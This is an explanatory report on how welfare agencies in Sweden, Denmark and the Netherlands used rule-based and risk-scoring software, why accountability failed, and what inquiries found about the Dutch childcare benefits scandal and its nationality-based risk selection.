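# Automated welfare decisions in Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands: how accountability failed and what the evidence shows

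## How welfare decisions are automated and who must answer for them

Automated decision-making in welfare is the use of software for some or all of the steps that lead to an official decision about a person's benefits. The software may fetch an applicant's income from a tax register, calculate a payment, select applications for a fraud check or issue the decision itself. Public bodies in Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands have used software for such steps. In surveys, people in all three countries report comparatively high confidence in public institutions, but investigators in each country have described errors or unequal treatment that went uncorrected for years.

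*Coded Injustice* (2024), a study of Denmark by the human rights organisation Amnesty International, uses "automated" more narrowly, only for systems in which no human takes part, and calls the others "semi-automated". The wider sense suits these countries better, because in most of the disputed systems officials still handled the cases that software had picked out.

### One claim, from application to appeal

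In Sweden, parents who have stayed home with a sick child apply to the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) for temporary parental allowance, and people without an income apply to their municipality for social assistance. If the application is digital, software can start processing it immediately. *Sweden*, a survey of the country's automation from around 2019 by the media researchers Anne Kaun and Julia Velkova, describes a program that Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden, has run since 2017. The program checks applications against other databases, such as the tax agency's.

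Data checks can cover much more than what the applicant wrote on the form. The Danish government set up Udbetaling Danmark in 2012 to pay most national benefits, and the pension institution ATP administers it. Its Joint Data Unit links registers on residence, citizenship, family, housing, work, income, tax, health and education. According to Amnesty International, the linked data also cover other members of a recipient's household.

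Next, the agency chooses which cases to investigate, since it cannot investigate them all. Parents in Sweden made about 978,000 applications for temporary parental allowance in 2017, and the agency selected 6,129 people for investigation, according to data obtained by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. It selected 5,082 of them using a statistical model and the other 1,047 at random. Danish authorities also act on anonymous reports from the public and on referrals from the police and tax authorities.

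An official then investigates. In the Swedish case, the official checks whether the agency paid for days on which the parent had no right to the money. Such an error may be accidental or fraudulent, and the Swedish data do not show which. Even so, the agency sends the applicants with the highest scores straight to "control investigations", the type it uses when it suspects intent, so they come under suspicion before an official has established anything about their case.

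In Trelleborg, the software issues the decision itself, which grants, refuses or changes the benefit. Swedish state agencies have been explicitly allowed to automate decisions in this way since July 2018, when parliament added a clause to the law on administrative procedure that lets an agency take a decision "in an automated manner".

If an agency later concludes that it paid too much, it demands the money back. In the Netherlands this stage did the most damage. The benefits office (Toeslagen), the part of the Dutch Tax Administration that paid childcare benefit, followed an "all or nothing" approach under which a small mistake could cost a parent the entire benefit. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, officials also refused payment plans to parents they judged to have acted with malice or gross negligence. These practices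 followed from an inflexible law without a hardship clause and from how officials and courts read it, and did not require software.

The last stage is appeal, usually first to the agency and then to a court. Appeals did little to help Dutch parents. The same committee found that until October 2019 the administrative courts set aside the general principles of good governance that should have protected people in need, including proportionality, which means that a measure may not burden a person more than its purpose justifies. A person can contest a refusal or a repayment demand, but someone a model has selected for investigation usually has no decision to appeal against yet.

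### Written rules and learned scores

These cases involve two kinds of software. One kind, the rule-based system, applies rules that people wrote in advance and learns nothing from data. A hypothetical example is a program that compares a household's registered income with a fixed minimum and pays the difference if the income is lower. Trelleborg's system is rule-based. It uses robotic process automation, software that does a clerk's routine steps, such as opening a register and copying a figure, across existing computer systems. Simon Vinge and Maja Fjaestad (2025), in *Algorithmic Rule*, point out that even a laminated flowchart on an office wall is an algorithm, and that bureaucracies aim for the same outcome in similar cases.

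The translation of law into code can go wrong. Welfare law often gives officials discretion to weigh a person's circumstances, and a programmer must either leave such cases to a human or replace the judgement with a fixed condition. Vinge and Fjaestad call it naive to think that laws are translated neutrally into code. A mistake in the translation affects every applicant in the same position, but anyone who has the code and knows the law can find it by reading.

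A risk-scoring model gives each applicant or recipient a score for the chance of error or fraud. Developers create the model by running a training program on past cases with known outcomes. The program looks for characteristics associated with errors, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The model then scores new applications, and the agency investigates those with the highest scores. A high score means that people with similar records made mistakes more often in the past, or that officials caught their mistakes more often. It does not establish that this applicant has made one. The possibility that officials caught some groups more often is a worry because, as Vinge and Fjaestad note, a model trained on skewed data will reproduce the skew.

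An outsider learns much less from reading the code of such a model. Every model of this kind produces false positives, which are people flagged for investigation whose applications contained no error. Whether the model is fair depends on whether false positives fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Assessing this requires the results of the investigations and checks on a random sample of cases, because without the sample nobody knows how common errors are among the people the model did not flag.

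### Being picked out and being refused

Selection means choosing whom to investigate, which is separate from deciding what that person receives or repays. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency has based much of its defence on this distinction. It told Lighthouse Reports that wrongly selecting some groups at higher rates does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. In a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said that people entitled to a benefit get it whether or not the system flagged them.

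The argument has some force, because a flag alone takes no money from anyone. But an investigation is a burden even for someone who is cleared, and Lighthouse Reports says investigations can leave people without benefits they are entitled to. The agency's position is also hard to reconcile with its own procedure for testing whether its models select groups equally, which would be pointless if selection did no harm. When asked why it had created the procedure, the agency said only that this was "appropriate".

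Human review, in which an official checks a case or proposal before the decision takes effect, may also be a weak safeguard. Vinge and Fjaestad argue that people tend to trust what machines produce, and that an employee may find it difficult or even impossible to reject a decision the system has proposed. This seems most worrying where the software fills in the answer and the official only confirms it. An investigator who receives a flagged name, by contrast, still has to find an error, although the flag may affect how hard they look.

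### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency or a minister, and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, as general praise for good government, but whether a relationship meets Bovens's narrower definition can be checked against facts.

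Each part of accountability can fail separately. An agency may supply only the information it chooses, or it may carry on as before after a forum condemns it. Scholars disagree over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens holds that it should, because the possibility of a sanction, even if the forum never imposes one, separates being held to account from merely providing information. Consequences need not be legal penalties, and can include a minister's resignation or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Under this definition, openness alone is not enough, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it.

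Courts, ombudsmen and data protection authorities can all demand an explanation for a welfare decision, and their powers differ considerably. Courts can overturn a decision, but only if someone brings a case. Ombudsmen investigate complaints against public bodies and usually cannot enforce their recommendations. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, but the government regarded the affair as isolated. Data protection authorities, the national regulators that enforce EU data protection law, can inspect systems and impose penalties. The Swedish authority opened an inspection of the Social Insurance Agency's model in June 2025 but closed it that November because the agency had since stopped using the model.

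Parliament has the strongest means of establishing the facts. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024) came from a full parliamentary inquiry, in which witnesses, including ministers, must appear and testify under oath and can be prosecuted for perjury if they lie. But the separate committee of 2020 complained that ministries had given it information slowly and sometimes incompletely.

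Auditors and specialised inspectorates can examine a system technically. A Swedish inspectorate, the ISF, did this in 2018 and concluded that the Social Insurance Agency's model did not meet the standard of equal treatment. The agency rejected the conclusion and went on using risk scoring for years. In Bovens's terms, the ISF passed judgement but the agency faced no consequence. Journalists, whom Bovens also counts as a possible forum, cannot compel anyone to answer, so they rely on publicity and the rights of access the law gives everyone.

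### Two legal rules: Article 22 and public access

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that are based on explicit consent, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Welfare agencies will normally rely on the last of these. The article spells out minimum protections only for contracts and consent: human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automation, lawmakers must decide which safeguards are suitable. The official commentary on the Swedish clause of 2018 describes the law's protection of individuals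 as sufficient and cites their right to appeal.

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies also depends on the word "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains automated processing as processing without human intervention. On that reading, a model that only flags people for an official to investigate would seem to fall outside the article, though the EU's Court of Justice has since considered when a score is itself a decision. The GDPR may soon change. The member states agreed their position on amendments on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). An earlier Council draft appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

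Sweden also has a much older rule, the principle of public access, which is part of the constitutional Freedom of the Press Act. Documents that an authority has received, drawn up or holds, including information stored on a computer, are open to anyone unless a law makes them secret. *The principle of public access to official documents*, published by the Government Offices of Sweden, lists the interests that can justify secrecy, including people's personal circumstances, the prevention of crime and an authority's own inspection and control work. Fraud detection involves all three. The Social Insurance Agency refused Lighthouse Reports' requests for three years, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters, and at one point withheld figures it had already published in its annual reports.

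### The four cases and their evidence

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch benefits office stopped parents' childcare benefit and demanded back everything it had paid them, sometimes over minor mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and used nationality to help select whom to check.

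In Denmark, Udbetaling Danmark was reportedly using about 60 models by 2019 to find people likely to be receiving benefits through fraud or error. Amnesty International concluded in 2024 that the data collection was disproportionate and that the models risked discriminating against marginalised groups. The authorities disputed parts of this, according to an editor's note to GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account of the investigation.

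The Swedish Social Insurance Agency introduced machine-learning risk scores in 2013 and withdrew the model for temporary parental allowance in 2025. In the 2017 data, this model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, lower earners and people without a degree more often than others.

Since 2017, Trelleborg has used a rule-based system to automate decisions on social assistance. The municipality did not explicitly tell applicants about this, and a journalist had to go to court to get the source code.

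Each case is best known through a different kind of evidence. The Dutch case is best known through parliamentary inquiries, whose sworn testimony and internal papers are good evidence of what ministers and senior officials knew. The inquiries are weaker on the software, because the 2020 committee's remit left out blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality. The data protection authority examined the use of nationality. Court records, source code and interviews document the Trelleborg case in Sweden, and they can show how the system was meant to work without showing how many applicants it treated wrongly. The Danish case is best known through Amnesty International's research, which took more than two years. Documents and interviews of the kind it gathered can establish which data an authority combines and how people experience control, but not how often a model flags them by mistake.

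The Swedish agency's data allow an estimate of that rate for one benefit in one year. The code is missing, so nobody outside the agency can say why the model treated groups differently. Lighthouse Reports had the opposite problem in its earlier work on Dutch and French systems, where it obtained working models but never the results of the investigations. One therefore cannot rank the three countries by how unfair or inaccurate their systems were. The published evidence would look much the same whether a Danish model was better or worse than the Swedish one. The cases are also not a fair sample of welfare software, because they are known only because parents, journalists, unions or campaigners pressed for information and eventually got some.

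## What official inquiries found about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance. Parents estimate their income and hours of childcare for the coming year, and the benefits office starts paying part of the bill, with a larger share for families who earn less. Parents must pay the rest, their "own contribution", and be able to prove that they did. The scheme began in 2005 with an inadequate computer system. Until 2011 the office checked applications only after it had started paying, in some cases five years later, and by then families had spent the money on childcare.

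The fullest account of what followed is *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), translated as *Unprecedented injustice*, a report by the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer). Its committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020 and used memos to establish who had known what.

### How a missing receipt became a debt

The office began a check by requesting documents such as contracts, timesheets and proof of payment. If it found a gap, such as a missing signature or a contribution the parent had not paid in full, it set the benefit for the whole year at zero and demanded everything back.

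An illustrative example shows the effect. Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000. The office pays €10,000 in benefit, which leaves an own contribution of €2,000, and the parent can prove only €1,700 of it. What the parent owes for the missing €300 depends on the rule:

| Rule | Parent repays |
|---|---|
| All or nothing | €10,000 |
| Cut the benefit by the unproven share of the own contribution (15%) | €1,500 |
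| Collect only the missing contribution | €300 |
| Recalculate the benefit on the costs the parent can prove | €250 |

The office applied the first rule until 2019. Marseille, a law professor who testified to the committee, said the courts would have accepted the second. Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance, wanted something like the third in 2012. The last resembles the rule since December 2019, under which the benefit still covers five-sixths of the cost, but the cost is counted as €11,700 instead of €12,000. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who could not prove €3 would also have owed €10,000, because the size of the gap made no difference.

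People who owed benefit money could normally ask for a personal payment plan. The Tax Administration set a monthly sum they could afford and stopped pursuing the remainder after two years, though for three more years it could deduct what was left from their benefits and tax refunds. People whose debt it blamed on intent or gross negligence were refused such a plan and had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, about €417 a month on a debt of €10,000. If they fell behind, the Tax Administration could seize their car or force the sale of their home, and in principle it never stopped collecting. Because the benefit rose as income fell, the poorest parents generally had the largest debts.

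Between 2012 and 2019 officials freely applied the label of intent or gross negligence, giving it to 25,000 to 35,000 people, often because a parent had reported too late that childcare had ended. An internal memo from February 2016 contained a proposal to label everyone who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. In December 2020 it was still unclear whether the office had acted on the proposal. The government later examined a sample of the labels and judged 94% of them unjustified by present standards. That figure includes cases in which officials had only failed to record or explain their reasons, so it does not mean that 94% of these parents were blameless.

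The number of parents hit by the all-or-nothing rule is harder to establish. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, links the rule to high repayment demands on 15% of parents. But that figure comes from testimony by the social affairs ministry's director of childcare about parents who had met every condition and had only made a wrong estimate for the year. An estimate that was off by half an hour a day could cost them €1,200. Such repayments were built into the scheme, and they helped to hide the others. Asscher, the minister of social affairs from 2012 to 2017, testified that he had believed they made up 90 or 95% of the problem.

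### How a strict reading became settled law

One division of the Council of State advises on draft laws, and another is the highest administrative court for benefits cases. In 2004 the advisory division recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet declined, arguing in effect that the benefits office had to process claims in a uniform, routine way and that exceptions would disrupt this. MPs drafted an amendment to add a general hardship clause but never put it to a vote.

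Even without the clause, the law contained no explicit all-or-nothing rule. Article 26 required the parent to repay the full amount that a recalculation left to recover. Read closely, this means the parent must return the whole difference between what the office paid and what the parent was entitled to, but not that a small gap reduces the entitlement to zero.

In 2009, while investigating childminding agencies that advertised "free" childcare, the office asked the State Advocate, the government's own lawyer, how to treat parents who had paid no contribution. The State Advocate advised it to lower their benefit and to assess each case individually, but considered the office's stricter reading arguable if parents got a chance to show what they had paid. The office adopted the stricter reading without that condition. It sought confirmation from the courts rather than consulting ministers. The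 Council of State agreed with the office in rulings from at least August 2011, and the office then extended the rule from unpaid contributions to paperwork errors.

The case of the agency De Appelbloesem shows how firmly these rulings constrained later decisions. Parents who had used the agency faced demands of up to a typical year's salary. The head of the Tax Administration, Veld, warned Weekers about this in October 2012 and proposed leaving alone the years for which the office had already made a final award. Weekers wanted to go further and ask parents only for the missing contribution, and on 17 December he approved a plan to do so. Two days later the Council of State ruled that the office had been right to set a parent's benefit at zero. In February 2013 the same officials advised full recovery because the law now seemed to leave no alternative, and Weekers gave in. The ruling also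 let parents keep their benefit if their childminder had handed the contribution back under a written gift agreement, although in practice these parents had paid nothing.

Legal scholars disagree about how much freedom the office still had by then. Marseille told the Tweede Kamer committee that the courts would certainly have upheld a proportional policy if the office had adopted it at the start, and that switching later was possible in principle but psychologically hard. Zijlstra, whom the committee asked to analyse the case law, thought the office had almost no legal room for leniency, because the judges believed the statute required the strict outcome. Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, argued that the office should have changed its reading of the statute before the judges did, because it was better placed to see the consequences. Scheltema's argument seems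 the strongest, since the office had chosen the strict reading and received the complaints.

### Why the court refused to weigh proportionality

In Dutch administrative law, the principle of proportionality does not apply where a specific statute leaves the authority no discretion. Until October 2019, the Council of State treated the benefits law as such a statute. It refused to apply the principle, however large a share of a family's childcare benefit was reclaimed, and overturned lower-court rulings to the contrary.

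Parents could not rely on human rights law either. The European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions, which the European Court of Human Rights has extended to include welfare benefits. Any interference with a possession must strike a fair balance, taking into account the person's good faith and means of subsistence. But the Council of State held in 2014 and 2016 that an advance is not a possession, because receiving one does not give people good reason to believe they are entitled to it. The Venice Commission objected that the office often established entitlement only years later, and that families had to live on the money in the meantime. The judges could not use the Dutch constitution either, because it forbids courts to test acts of parliament against it.

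The same judges did weigh proportionality in other disputes about means-tested benefits. In October 2014, for example, they considered whether ending a benefit was reasonable in relation to the aim. So they were able to assess proportionality, but thought they could not do so for childcare repayments.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position in two judgments, although the wording of Article 26 had not changed. The office could now set the benefit according to the costs a parent had paid, and it had to weigh the consequences of demanding repayment. The judges explained that they had seen from the many similar cases before them over the years how serious and extensive the financial consequences were.

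This explains only part of the delay. A court may well need many cases to see that a problem is general, and the Venice Commission suspected that information was not passing well from the district courts to the highest court. But every appeal concerned a specific sum, and the lower-court rulings that the Council of State overturned contained the alternative reading. The Council's judgments also came late, two weeks after the responsible state secretaries had decided to work out a proportional rule.

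The Tweede Kamer committee concluded that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individuals and had contributed substantially to the continuation of a harsh practice. The president of the Council of State's judicial division replied in the article *Between law and justice*. The committee had not found that the court discriminated, but in November 2021 the head of the Dutch data protection authority called it guilty of discrimination, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

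### Stopping benefits for whole groups

The all-or-nothing rule did the most damage when the office applied it to hundreds of parents at once. This practice grew out of a scandal unrelated to childcare in spring 2013, when Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Weekers visited the benefits office and told the staff that enough was enough. The office received €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it recovered the money by reducing unjustified benefit payments, and its managers used that target to guide their decisions until 2019. To meet it in late 2018, they moved staff from handling objections to carrying out checks and postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks.

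In August 2013 senior tax officials created a team to pursue "facilitators" of fraud, such as dishonest childminding agencies. The team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, had no power to stop benefits itself, so it passed its suspicions to the benefits office. Until mid-2016, that office often announced that it would stop the benefits of every parent who used a suspected agency, and then asked each parent for extensive proof.

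Tax officials knew that the groups they were dealing with would include honest parents. In February 2014 Blokpoel, who was responsible for the team, told colleagues that it was dealing with groups of customers who were 80% wrong and 20% right. The Venice Commission describes this as the assumption on which the team worked. Blokpoel testified that no data supported the percentages and that the remark was a warning. Veld still accepted the approach. The managers decided to tell their political superiors about the 20%, but left the item on their action list for a long time and then dropped it. The committee found no evidence that anyone had carried it out, although Veld testified to having told politicians several times that the good would suffer with the bad.

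Even if the figure had been right, it would not have justified the method. In a group of 300 parents, 60 would have done nothing wrong, and the office stopped their money before looking at their files. The figure also depended on what counted as wrong. The ministry of social affairs knew in early 2014 that about 80% of timesheets were missing at childminding agencies, so strict checks were bound to find faults nearly everywhere. In the later case of the childcare organisation De Parel, officials calculated that 87% of the parents had no right to benefit after their objections. Under an all-or-nothing rule, that number may largely reflect bad record-keeping rather than mass fraud.

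The best-known group case is CAF 11, an investigation of a childminding agency called Dadim. It began with two tips from the municipal health service in 2011. Officials visited 16 childminders in late 2013, and on 10 April 2014 a team at the benefits office decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. The form ordering the stop gave little or no reason. The investigators did not inspect the agency's books until late May. They then consulted the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutor, and together concluded that the agency had committed no fraud.

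The conclusion did not help the parents. The office confirmed the decision to stop their benefit in almost every case and demanded repayment for 2012, 2013 and 2014. It did not tell parents which documents were missing, so they could hardly write a proper objection, and it left objections waiting for up to two years. As with Dadim, most CAF investigations of childcare providers led to parents losing their benefit, though almost none led to a prosecution.

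### Warnings between 2013 and 2019

After the Appelbloesem episode, warnings kept reaching people who could have changed the rule. In August 2013, officials at the ministry of social affairs told Asscher that full recovery felt like a very severe punishment for parents who had broken the rules unknowingly. Asscher stressed in response that parents needed better information. Appelbloesem parents with debts from about €8,000 to more than €30,000 then wrote letters. Asscher replied that a minister could not intervene in individual cases, and told the committee years later that he felt ashamed rereading the exchange.

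The best chance of a change came in late 2014. Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, read a memo about De Parel and asked in the margin why the office reclaimed the whole benefit and not just the missing contribution. Tax officials drafted a proposal to base the benefit on what parents had paid. But the social affairs ministry was responsible for the rules, and the finance ministry only carried them out. In January 2015, social affairs officials told the finance ministry that they did not intend to change the law, and they never showed the proposal to Asscher. Wiebes had agreed to call Asscher if they refused, but nobody told Wiebes that they had, and the call was forgotten.

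Wiebes became suspicious again in early 2016 and summoned the team handling De Parel. The officials described so much misconduct by parents that he stopped being suspicious, which he later considered a mistake.

In March 2017 one of the office's own lawyers warned it about CAF 11. Its managers had asked Palmen, the newly appointed coordinator for legal matters, to look into the affair. On 8 March the Council of State ruled for a parent in the affair, finding that the office had stopped the advance carelessly and against the rules. Five days later Palmen concluded in a memo that the office had acted reprehensibly. The memo listed the failures, from the wrong legal ground for the stops to the neglected objections, and advised the managers to compensate the parents and rethink the office's procedures. The managers discussed the memo the next day without going into its substance and decided to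 examine every parent individually again. The parents' lawyer, González Pérez, had expected a settlement, but officials asked for documents again.

The memo should have been archived with the minutes, but nobody did this. In June 2019 officials used it in a briefing for Snel, by then state secretary, but the next version of the briefing did not mention it. The committee could not establish who had removed the reference. Parliament received a copy of the memo without the crucial passages in October 2020, and the full text that December, after committee members had read from it aloud at a hearing.

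The National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the CAF 11 families on 9 August 2017. Its findings were close to Palmen's, and it recommended that the office apologise and offer the parents compensation. Wiebes thought the draft response admitted guilt too one-sidedly and wrote that "we" should not be too humble. Five weeks later the MP Omtzigt asked whether parents had suffered unnecessary damage, and Wiebes answered that nothing had shown this. Wiebes later told the committee that this answer was incomprehensible, bewildering, wrong and idiotic. Snel took over in October and agreed to apologise only to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the benefit. Anyone who wanted damages could apply individually. Officials had assured Snel that the procedure had changed in 2016, and Snel regarded the affair as closed.

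Journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reopened the matter. Their questions led the office to re-examine its files, and on 4 June 2019 Snel learned how weak the grounds for CAF 11 had been. Yet when he was told that summer that officials were still forcibly collecting debts from parents in other CAF cases, he agreed to let them continue. The officials stopped in early November, after pressure from MPs.

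Weekers and Wiebes both attributed this to a "layer of clay" in the Tax Administration that stopped bad news from reaching the top. There is good evidence for this explanation, including the history of Palmen's memo and the silence until October 2019 about how officials used the label of gross negligence. But it also suits the people who offered it. Asscher and Wiebes both received written warnings that recovering benefits in full was ruining people, and neither pursued them far. The Tweede Kamer committee blamed both officials and ministers. Officials played problems down, and ministers did not ask further questions, partly because each warning concerned a single case that everyone already thought of as fraud.

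### What the three inquiries concluded

The 2020 committee had less than six months to answer the House's questions about what ministers and top officials had known between 2013 and November 2019, how they had directed the fraud policy and why it had lasted so long. Its remit excluded blacklists, risk profiles, junior officials and the role of the House itself, but the committee still criticised parliament for passing a very harsh law. It concluded overall that the benefits office, the legislature and the courts had all violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and that parents had not stood a chance for years.

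The committee was more cautious about individual responsibility. It found that Weekers, Wiebes, Asscher and the prime minister, Rutte, had helped to initiate a hard line on fraud, but that neither Weekers nor Wiebes had known at the time how the office treated whole groups of parents. The second finding is weaker because the decisions to act against fraud are documented, whereas the evidence that the two men did not know is largely their own testimony and the absence of documents that contradict it. Testimony sometimes conflicted. Blokpoel said that top tax officials had been very uneasy about the all-or-nothing rule (in Dutch, they had "stomach ache"), while Wiebes said he had read the one relevant memo as a warning that they were being too soft. The absence of documents proves little, because the committee also found that ministries kept poor records and differed widely in whether they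 archived ministers' notes at all.

The report appeared on 17 December 2020. On 15 January 2021 Rutte apologised to the parents on behalf of the government, and the cabinet resigned the same day. It stayed on as a caretaker government and was still in office that October.

By then parliament had asked the Venice Commission which laws and practices had left citizens unprotected. Four of its members held two days of online meetings with Dutch institutions and otherwise relied mainly on translations of the existing reports. Their opinion is valuable as legal analysis, but it therefore adds little independent evidence about the facts. They found "serious and systemic" shortcomings in all branches of government. They also considered the Netherlands a well-functioning state whose safeguards had worked in the end, though far too slowly. Verfassungsblog (2021), a forum for constitutional lawyers,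 reported that the delay had caused thousands of families severe financial trouble, damaged relationships, and psychological and physical illness.

The favourable half of that judgement is hard to accept as it stands. The Commission counts the Ombudsman's report among the mechanisms that worked, but observes in the same opinion that the report did not seem to prompt rapid action by parliament or government. Questions from journalists and MPs finally moved Snel to act, and these depended on the persistence of a few people, including González Pérez and Omtzigt.

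The 2024 inquiry examined fraud policy and public services in general, not only childcare benefit. Its committee worked from February 2022 to February 2024, according to its covering letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024). It concluded that the state had been blind to people and to the law and had violated fundamental rights. According to a speech that the Tweede Kamer (2024) published on receiving the report, checks and balances did not function, and nobody acted on signals that were plainly there.

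These findings resemble those of 2020. In a set of parliamentary questions, *Vragen van het lid Stultiens*, Stultiens (2024) cited the inquiry as finding that another such scandal could happen tomorrow, and asked why prevention was taking so long. In its first response, *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the cabinet did not dispute the inquiry's account of the past. It recalled that an earlier cabinet had called the affair a black page in the history of Dutch government, and wrote that it again agreed with that description.

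### How much the software contributed

The inquiries provide weaker evidence of what the software contributed to the harm. The Venice Commission wrote that algorithms had "systematised" discriminatory practices, relying on the data protection authority's findings about nationality. But it also said it could not establish causal links between particular facts and the failures of legal protection.

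The CAF 11 case started with two tips, and officials decided to stop the benefits, so the harm did not depend on a model. In the scheme's early years, a lack of good software was part of the problem, because late checks let several years of advances build up into one debt.

The software may have mattered more in other cases. A self-learning risk model also selected applications for officials to check by hand, and the parents it selected faced the same demand for documents and the same penalty for a gap. In February 2014 the tax managers decided to supplement their risk selection with files from the CAF investigations, so suspicion of a childminding agency could influence whom the office checked later. Working out how much harm came through the risk model and how much through the CAF investigations would require a record of what first prompted the check on each affected parent.

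## What regulators and courts found about Dutch risk selection

The best evidence about the benefits office's software is a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Prompted by a tip in April 2017, the authority inspected the office's systems, questioned its staff and demanded internal documents. It was investigating the use of nationality, so it described the rest of the software only in outline.

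### How the risk classification model worked

When a parent applied for childcare benefit or reported a change, software calculated the amount and prepared a draft decision. Once a month it turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions and set up the payments, without an official looking at them. From 2013 the office used a risk-scoring model, the "risk classification model", to pick out drafts for an official to check beforehand.

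The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones. The model scored each new application from 0 to 1, with a higher score the more it resembled the incorrect examples. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen indicators, including the number of children and the distance between the family's home and the childcare. According to the Tax Administration, an application could reach a high score only through a combination of indicators.

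The authority did not explain how the office decided which examples were incorrect. If the office used the results of its own checks, which seems likely, the model learned the office's all-or-nothing standard. It would then have been trained to detect families who struggled with paperwork as much as fraud.

Each month the 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials. The office also said it checked, in principle, every application that scored above 0.8 and then added the highest-scoring ones below that. Both descriptions can be true if fewer than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8.

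The official who received a case could not see which indicators had produced the score and, as the Tax Administration confirmed in writing, did not know why the system had selected it. The official might check some data without contacting the parent, telephone, ask for documents or invite the parent to a service counter. The new payment could be held up in the meantime, and if the official approved the application, the office paid the arrears. The office's director said the aim was to catch mistakes before they grew into large repayments. That aim was sensible, but parents could not clear up the suspicion because the official could not tell them what had caused it.

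The authority concluded that Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, did not apply to the model because an official reviewed every selected case. The article did apply in principle to the monthly awards. Dutch law exempts solely automated decisions that follow from fixed legal criteria, and the authority considered the right to object and appeal a sufficient safeguard. The exemption does not cover profiling, so the office could not have relied on it to let the model refuse applications by itself.

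### Three uses of nationality

A parent must be Dutch or live lawfully in the Netherlands to receive childcare benefit, so the office needed to know applicants' nationality. The authority accepted this but objected to three things the office did with nationality data beyond checking eligibility.

The office stored the second nationality of Dutch citizens, which it had copied from the population register. The register stopped recording this information in January 2014, but the office kept its old records, although a second nationality makes no difference to a Dutch citizen's entitlement. In May 2018 its system held a dual nationality for 1.4 million people. The system covered the whole population, so many of them may never have applied for childcare benefit. The Tax Administration could not reconstruct how many were Dutch applicants for this benefit. By January 2020, 110,000 records were left,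 and 3,400 of the people concerned had applied for it. Under the GDPR a public body may process personal data if its public task requires it. The office's task did not require these records, so storing them was unlawful, although the authority did not call it discriminatory.

The office also used nationality as an indicator in the model, distinguishing only between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch, and the authority found no sign that dual nationality had ever raised a score. A German registered in Utrecht and a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit both counted as non-Dutch, although each could be fully entitled to the benefit. The authority said the office could have combined nationality with registration or residence status, which would have predicted entitlement better and relied less on nationality. Because this milder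 alternative existed, the indicator was unnecessary and therefore unlawful. It was also discriminatory because, without objective justification, it made non-Dutch applicants more likely to be checked.

How much higher is unknown, because the authority's report gives the points for nationality in the May 2018 scorecard (8 for one value and −1 for the other) but not for the other indicators. The authority could confirm the use of nationality only from March 2016, because the office had not documented earlier training. The Tax Administration itself dated its use to 2013. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 after training showed that it no longer improved the predictions. The office might well have kept it if it had still helped to predict errors.

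Finally, officials used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. In July 2013, soon after the scandal over the Bulgarian gang, the office ordered monthly counts of applications by nationality. The authority could not establish how long the counts continued or what came of them, because the employee responsible had deleted the searches, citing the GDPR. When the office received a tip about a childminding agency, staff also retrieved the parents' nationalities, because they believed that a shared nationality could be a sign of organised abuse. Nationality was a standard field in the search template, and it appeared in all 213 searches between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019.

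In two cases from 2014, officials searched for all benefit applicants of one nationality. In the first, tax inspectors had found false donation deductions in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. In response, the benefits office retrieved data on all Ghanaian benefit applicants, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. In its own analysis, the office found no clear link between nationality and abuse and considered location a likelier explanation. The Tax Administration said it had not investigated these people further, but the authority could not verify this. In the second case, two citizen service numbers from an old fraud investigation became active again. The office retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the preceding months, rated 246 as risky and decided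 to send them a "counter letter".

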